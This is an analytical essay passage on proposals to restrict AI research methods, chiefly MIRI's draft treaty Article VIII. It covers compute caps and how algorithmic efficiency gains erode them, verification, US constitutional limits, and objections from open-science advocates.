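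The trial had so few successes that it could also have missed a large effect. Its main result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The models date from mid-2025, and no published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory work with newer ones. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis arguing that researchers overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, because newer models can guide users accurately through difficult practical work. But that analysis assessed the guidance, and a novice may not be able to follow even accurate instructions.

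Language models help much more with work done entirely on a computer. In a 2026 study, Chan and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Laboratory robots are also beginning to take over some of the physical work. In one experiment, a robot following instructions written by an AI model assembled DNA with the intended sequence. If robots come to do most of the delicate work, novices' lack of manual skill will offer less protection, and what the models know and whom they answer will matter more.

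## Proposals to ban AI research methods

Controls on a model's data and answers limit what users can get from it, but they don't stop anyone from building a more capable one. Some researchers would therefore ban the methods that make models more capable. No government appears to have done this yet. OpenAI and the US government have both tried the narrower step of restricting access to the weights of finished models.

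### Two attempts to hold back weights

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then two Brown University students had published their own copy. OpenAI spent the nine months studying how convincing readers found the model's text and how well software could detect it. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

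The staged release of GPT-2 delayed outside researchers' access to the largest version by some months. It probably prevented little, since people seem to have done little harm with the full model afterwards. It also did not restrict the method. OpenAI explained in its paper that GPT-2 was mostly a larger network trained on more text than its predecessor, and the company and its competitors later built far more capable models in the same way.

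In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It made exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. The rule did not cover published weights, which anyone could already download, or unpublished models less capable than the best published one. It would therefore have covered fewer models each time somebody released a better open-weight model. As with the 2015 proposal on hacking tools, a company could also have avoided it by putting its weights online, where the governments the rule was meant to keep them from could download them.

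On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with other countries. The episode provides no evidence of what the control would have stopped. The department does not appear to have adopted another control on weights since. However, the June 2026 order to Anthropic about foreign nationals shows that officials can restrict a particular model without such a control.

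### What Article VIII would restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to restrict methods directly. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current techniques. They have written a model treaty to prevent this. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would cap the computation used to train a model and move most AI chips into monitored data centres. *Article VIII* would also restrict five kinds of research:

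1. improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, that would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
2. ways to train models on scattered computers or on widely available hardware;
3. research into kinds of AI other than machine learning;
4. advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
5. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

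The first category is extremely broad. It covers a model's architecture, the selection and generation of its training data, and any later training such as fine-tuning. It leaves out techniques that do not change the model's weights, such as writing better prompts.

A new international agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the agency review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. A state university could not teach a banned technique, even if nobody there used it.

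The agency's secretariat could also propose changes to these boundaries. If it thought delay would be dangerous, its director-general could change them immediately for thirty days, after which a 15-member council would have to approve the change. A lawful project might therefore become illegal the day after it began. The drafters had a good reason for this flexibility, because nobody writing a list now could anticipate the next important method. The US list of 15 pathogens failed because it lacked such flexibility. But it also means that the treaty's text determines rather little of what scientists may do.

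*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a narrower version. It restricts a training method only if the method would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. It permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if the research does not advance general abilities. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and both would have to agree.

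The explanatory notes to the November version don't match this narrower wording. They state that the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". A ban that broad would stop a great deal of work that the article would allow.

### How quickly a cap loses its force

Both versions would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a strict limit that between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded by mid-2025. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre.

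The difficulty is that a cap limits computation, whereas the drafters want to limit capability. As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years the cap that keeps the same capability out of reach is:

Required cap = 10²⁴ / gᵗ

If efficiency triples every year, the cap must fall 27-fold in three years, to about 3.7 × 10²² operations. If it rises sixfold a year, the cap must fall 216-fold over the same period, to about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which a training run needs any approval.

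The table extends this to faster rates. Its third column relies on an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap needed after three years | Time 16 H100s would take to reach that cap | Time until 10²² operations achieve what 10²⁴ do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.2 years |
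| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 18 hours | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes | 1.1 years |

The last column gives the time until anyone with 16 of these chips could, in about a week and without permission, produce a model as capable as one at today's cap, if the thresholds stayed the same.

Nobody knows which row is right. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Scher and colleagues use the lowest of these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives higher but broadly consistent ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests the gain may be tenfold or more, but also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions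 could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For a given level of capability, it finds the least computation any model had used to reach that level by each date, and measures how quickly that minimum fell. The method probably exaggerates the problem for a treaty. The first model to reach a level has often used far more computation than it needed, which makes the next ones look very efficient. Later developers can also train on the output of stronger models, but a working cap would stop new stronger models from being built.

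The cap might also slow progress by limiting the gains from new algorithms. Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that these gains grow as models use more computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 8. At that rate, the cap would need to fall only about sevenfold in three years to offset efficiency gains. But 10¹⁸ is a million times smaller than the treaty's cap, so the slowdown at the cap would probably be smaller.

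Governments could leave research alone and keep lowering the cap, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes. This works for a while, but after ten years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, the cap would have to be about 59,000 times lower, and 16 H100s could reach it in 18 minutes. Enforcing it would mean monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and possibly unworkable. A single invention could also disrupt any schedule of reductions. According to one study they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

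Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. The arithmetic supports his conclusion for a halt of several decades, the kind MIRI has in mind, but much less for a pause of a year or two. Unless the fastest estimates are right, negotiators could allow for the progress made in that time by setting the cap ten or twenty times lower at the start.

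### Three methods and the draft's categories

Suppose a graduate student finds a way to train any model with 10% less computation. The book's draft restricts her work because it makes AI more efficient to develop. The November version restricts only dramatic savings, so she could probably publish. But eleven such savings in succession would cut the computation needed by more than two-thirds (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31), about a year's progress at the threefold rate. The agency would have to ban small improvements, or permitted research would gradually make the cap ineffective. The US pathogen policy has the same difficulty with a grant that funds a hundred experiments, each only slightly risky.

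Her method would also make it cheaper to train a model that reads X-rays. The November version's exemption for specific applications does not clearly protect her, because the method works for every kind of model.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is harder to classify. A researcher might discover why a model loses track of long arguments. The discovery changes no weights, so the book's draft seems to allow it. If retraining the model to correct the fault makes it reason better, the researcher has improved a training method, which the draft restricts. Correcting the fault while the model is running, without altering its weights, appears to be exempt under the definition, even though the improvement is the same. The notes to the November version close this gap by including improvements in how models run, but they may then also cover the discovery itself,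 because once it is published, everyone knows what to fix.

Stopping interpretability research would defeat the purpose of the halt. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have a record of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and interpretability is one of the main ways they hope to achieve this. The book's draft invites governments to help fund this research.

Learning from human feedback is a real example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of the system's attempts, a second model learns to predict which attempt they will prefer, and the system is trained to score well with that second model. The researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language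 model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method helps make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, and it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

The book's draft would have restricted reinforcement learning from human feedback, because its first category explicitly includes reinforcement learning. Under the November version, the decision would have depended on when reviewers considered the method. In 2017, a reviewer who saw it produce a simulated backflip would have had little reason to expect ChatGPT. By 2022 the gain in usefulness was obvious, but reviewers could still have disagreed about whether the method brought superintelligence closer or just made existing abilities easier to use. If they had banned it, developers would have lost one of their main safety techniques.

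The agency would probably class all three methods as controlled and decide case by case what each researcher could do. In practice, Article VIII would work more like the committees that review pathogen research than like a clear-cut ban, except that rival governments would choose the members.

### Catching people who break the ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a treaty banning some AI research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists, sting operations, AI systems that read companies' code, and review of papers before publication. Scher does not try to settle which research the treaty should ban.

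Counting chips would miss much of the research. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers came up with about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Later stages of research are easier to detect because they need more chips. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually have to run the larger experiments. Inspectors at monitored data centres could also look for undeclared training methods.

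Researchers may be easier to find than chips, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the effort going into such research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but admits that this is speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, even a ban that left 10% of the effort in place would stretch the 27-fold gain from three years to thirty.

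This calculation assumes that people do the research. Once AI models can do most of it, someone with a hidden cluster and a copy of a capable model would not need to recruit scientists. Barnett also expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective after that.

Much of this enforcement would intrude on the privacy of law-abiding researchers. The book's draft suggests that the agency could monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted topics or were working in adjacent fields. The November version still proposes monitoring employment but no longer mentions whereabouts. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the 28 measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

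### Whether US law would allow it

In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching a method would raise the question that *Bernstein* left unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that people don't use to express ideas to one another. If they are right, the 2025 export rule was easier to defend under the First Amendment than Article VIII would be. A court might find the distinction less clear, though, since researchers do publish weights so that others can study them.

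Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research most strongly, and say courts may treat a company's research as a less protected form of speech. Congress might therefore find it easier to restrict companies, but a ban on companies alone would achieve little if universities could still publish the same methods.

Mark and Scher also consider a law that would classify AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons data. This would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to prove that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They suggest that the outcome may depend on whether a court believes there is such a threat from AI that does not do what its makers intend.

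Immediacy would probably be the hardest part to prove. A paper that makes training 10% cheaper does harm only if someone later combines its method with many other advances to build a dangerous model. In the *Progressive* case, however, Judge Warren accepted a threat that was almost as remote.

Prosecuting someone after publication might require the government to reveal more secrets in court to prove its case. Officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline instead.

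Mark and Scher think licensing the release of models would be easier to defend than requiring secrecy for research, provided developers got fair procedures. Either would need a new law, because courts expect Congress to authorise such major powers clearly. Agencies are also usually slow to make rules, so the United States would struggle to apply a change that the treaty's director-general made overnight. Signing the treaty would not remove these obstacles, since the Constitution overrides treaties.

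The government has more freedom to choose what research it funds, and it has used that freedom to ban funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting the funding and publication of AI research. But private companies pay for most of the work on frontier models, so withholding grants would make little difference.

### Objections and MIRI's replies

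Advocates of open science argue that secrecy makes AI less safe. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a statement that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and many other researchers signed it. If an agency banned publication of a method, outside scientists could not check whether it was as dangerous as the agency claimed, or adapt it to make models more reliable.

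The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already too widespread to contain, and that trying to contain it would concentrate AI in a few organisations whose failure would then affect everyone. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse and accidents.

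Scher and colleagues reply that defences may come too late or not at all. Software makers may eventually fix most flaws in their products, but attackers could have capable AI before then, and some biological weapons may have no adequate defence. This reasonably answers the general claim that openness favours defenders, but it doesn't show that the risks of a particular training method are more like those of biological weapons than those of software flaws.

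They concede that governments could become authoritarian by abusing the power to track researchers and chips. They consider the alternative worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. If it is a century away, the treaty would create the surveillance long before there was any such power to prevent.

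They also admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced the November version, expresses the hope that the limits can be narrow enough to have a negligible effect outside AI. That may be achievable for research on algorithms, but it is doubtful for chips, because the factories that make the most advanced AI chips use much the same processes to make chips for phones and other computers. A ban on improving those processes would affect almost everyone who buys electronics.

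The drafters rely heavily on precedents. *Article VIII* of the November version cites the born-secret rule, the export controls on encryption and the secrecy orders on patents. These show that governments have claimed such powers, but the encryption controls are a weak argument for using them. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, adds the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but warns against thinking of the plan as normal. Those treaties mainly restrict weapons, materials and products, and none forbids a general research method that whole industries use every day.

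Another objection is that governments could wait for clearer evidence of danger. Barnett answers that it may then be too late. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, so no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. He therefore recommends tracking chips now, which would cost relatively little and would not commit anyone to a ban on research.

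The main disagreement is about probability. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are researchers' opinions. The benefit of a research ban is also limited to the part of the risk that it would remove and a cap on computation would not.

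### Proposals made in 2026

By late 2026, no government appeared to have proposed banning a method of AI research. The closest thing from industry was a July statement about automated AI research, the use of AI models to build their successors. IFP, a US think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, says the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists from several laboratories.

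The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow this work down but did not name any technique to ban. IFP's report on the statement recommends that national AI institutes develop shared guidelines and ways to verify what other countries are doing.

Slowing automated AI research would still require distinguishing it from ordinary programming, since the same model can write a shop's website and the code for training its own successor. Scher offers one of the few suggestions specific enough to test, a treaty that could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could in principle measure both.

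The limit on code resembles filtering hazardous biology from training data, but it would remove something far more people use. A model trained on little code would probably be a poor programmer, and writing software is among the most valuable things these models do. A model could also pass the test and still be able to do the research because, as Scher acknowledges, nobody can yet determine the full extent of a model's abilities.
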